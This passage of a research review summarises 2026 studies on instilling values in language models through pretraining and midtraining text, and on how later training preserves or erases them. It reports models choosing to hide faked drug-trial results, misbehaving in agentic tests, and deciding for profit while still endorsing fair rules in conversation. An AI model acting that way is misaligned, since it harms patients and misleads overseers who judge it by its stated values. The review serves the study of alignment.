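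The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another trained on the same comments only at the end, and a third, ordinary model did not train on them. All three then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations, whose answers had the same reflective, constitution-citing style as the comments.

The team tested the finished assistants on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and can report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The assistant trained on comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary one. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the ordinary assistant favoured learning and creativity. Training on the comments only at the end changed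 neither result, although it did make the assistant comply with fewer harmful requests.

This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found that late documents work well. One possible reason is that their questions closely resembled their documents, while these dilemmas tested whether a model would apply general principles to a new kind of case, which may take longer to learn. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, including comments throughout training reduced risky choices by only about 2 points. The benefit grew with more training, but both studies have few runs, and nobody knows whether the benefit would keep growing in much larger models.

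The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, and it largely disappeared when the team used ordinary answers in the example conversations. They conclude that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character in the comments, a step they call persona binding. Some of the pretraining carried over by itself. After the team removed every example conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, the assistant still cited that article about a fifth as often as before, while the ordinary assistant never did.

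Like Tice and colleagues, the team measured values by the probability a model gave to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The results therefore show which option an assistant prefers, but not what it would say when asked an open moral question.

In an early report, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that the *Safety Pretraining* model did worst on harmful requests that imitate educational material. They suspect that rewriting so many harmful pages as lessons made it less cautious with anything that looks like a lesson.

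### Reports that favour animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose concern for animal welfare, a value that ordinary safety training mostly ignores. They generated about 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports and policy papers. Without ever telling the reader to care about animals, the documents portray this concern as something that competent organisations and helpful AI systems naturally show, and that leads to better results.

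The team trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.1 on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then asked both copies 26 open-ended questions about farming, wildlife, research and other subjects. A language model graded the answers on points such as whether they considered the animals' interests and suggested ways to reduce harm.

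| Unrelated example conversations added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents started far ahead, but its advantage was gone after 5,000 conversations unrelated to animals. The first comparison is also uneven, because that model trained on about 5.1 million tokens and the other on 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say that the experiment compares two whole training methods, not two kinds of text.

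For a fairer comparison, the team used the same method to make documents about urban density, a subject with similar politics. The model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on the animal questions, and the model trained on the urban density documents scored 44.8%. The first model also showed more compassion towards people, whom the animal documents never mentioned.

The model used to write the documents mattered nearly as much. With the same instructions, documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Each score comes from a single training run, but the result gives some support to the suspicion that phi-1.5 was mild partly because of the model that wrote its textbooks.

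### Why some effects last and others fade

In Tice and colleagues' study, the effect of 500 million tokens survived training on about two million conversations. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal study, 5,000 conversations were enough to erase the effect. The amount of text is a more likely explanation for this difference than the order of training, because the animal study used about a hundredth as much text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that order explains it, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary example conversations still greatly reduced its compassion scores.

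The content of the later examples also matters. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters to decide which ship to send on a trading run. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example decisions that fitted both motives. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if its earlier training text had been about the charter.

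When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first, that figure fell to 13%, so a few clear examples outweighed a vast amount of pretraining text. Yet in conversation, the two versions of the model explained and endorsed the charter about equally often. Moral text in pretraining can therefore keep affecting how a model talks about its values after it has stopped affecting the model's decisions. An evaluation based only on answers to moral questions would have missed the difference.

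The effect of added text seems to last best when post-training supports it. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about a model's principles, then on example conversations that put those principles into practice. In tests where models act on their own, these models misbehaved less than models trained only on the conversations, with either 1,250 or 80,000 conversations. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding about matching answers, and it may explain why OpenAI, which used no supporting examples, found so little effect. Most assistants' post-training doesn't cover eating meat, so a stance learned in pretraining might last because nothing contradicts it, or it might fade, as the effect of the animal documents did.

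### The message matters more than the register

Some comparisons in these studies change a text's message while keeping its register the same, and others do roughly the opposite.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues: good or bad examples | Subject and types of document | What the AI chooses | 9% or 51% misaligned choices |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh: animals or urban density | Style and method of writing | Subject and implied value | 56% or 45% for animal compassion |
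| Minder and colleagues: moral comments or summaries | Short notes added to web pages | Whether the note makes a moral judgment | Summaries hardly improved constitution scores |
| Minder and colleagues: first or third person | Moral comments added to web pages | Whose voice the comment uses | Third-person comments hardly improved them either |
| Tice and colleagues: articles or stories | An AI behaves well | Genre, and closeness to the test | Articles worked much better |

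The first comparison is the most useful because both sets of documents include textbook chapters, research papers and news articles, so an explanatory register alone can't account for the 42-point gap between them. Neutral summaries, the closest thing here to encyclopedic text, did little to improve a model's values. Both results count against the idea that a calm, informative style makes a model behave better regardless of what the text says.

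Register still has some influence. Minder and colleagues' comments worked when written in the first person but not in the third, perhaps because an assistant also speaks in the first person and could adopt their voice directly. They ran this comparison only on the smaller models. Encyclopedias present moral views in the third person, so even a clear moral verdict in one might not carry over to an assistant's own answers.

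The stories in the last row included public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories worked less well than articles because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and because these stories rarely involved the high-stakes decisions in the test. The second reason concerns subject matter rather than register, so the comparison can't show whether models learn morality better from explanatory prose than from fiction.

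None of the teams measured tone in the sense of style. The nearest evidence is a personality questionnaire that Tice and colleagues gave their models. Good examples lowered base models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly affected broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences. A model's moral choices can apparently change without much change in its general manner.

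The animal documents come closest to showing how ordinary reference text might shift values. They are impersonal and contain no commands, yet they changed a model's answers by always presenting one attitude as normal and sensible. Encyclopedias and textbooks also do this on questions their authors consider settled, such as whether slavery was wrong. On disputed questions they describe several views, so the model has no consistent attitude to learn.

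Describing a view may also be a weak way to teach it. Baines and colleagues trained models on examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. When the largest model was first trained on documents about the charter, its compliance with the other two rules rose from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them, which is how an encyclopedia would normally treat an ethical principle.
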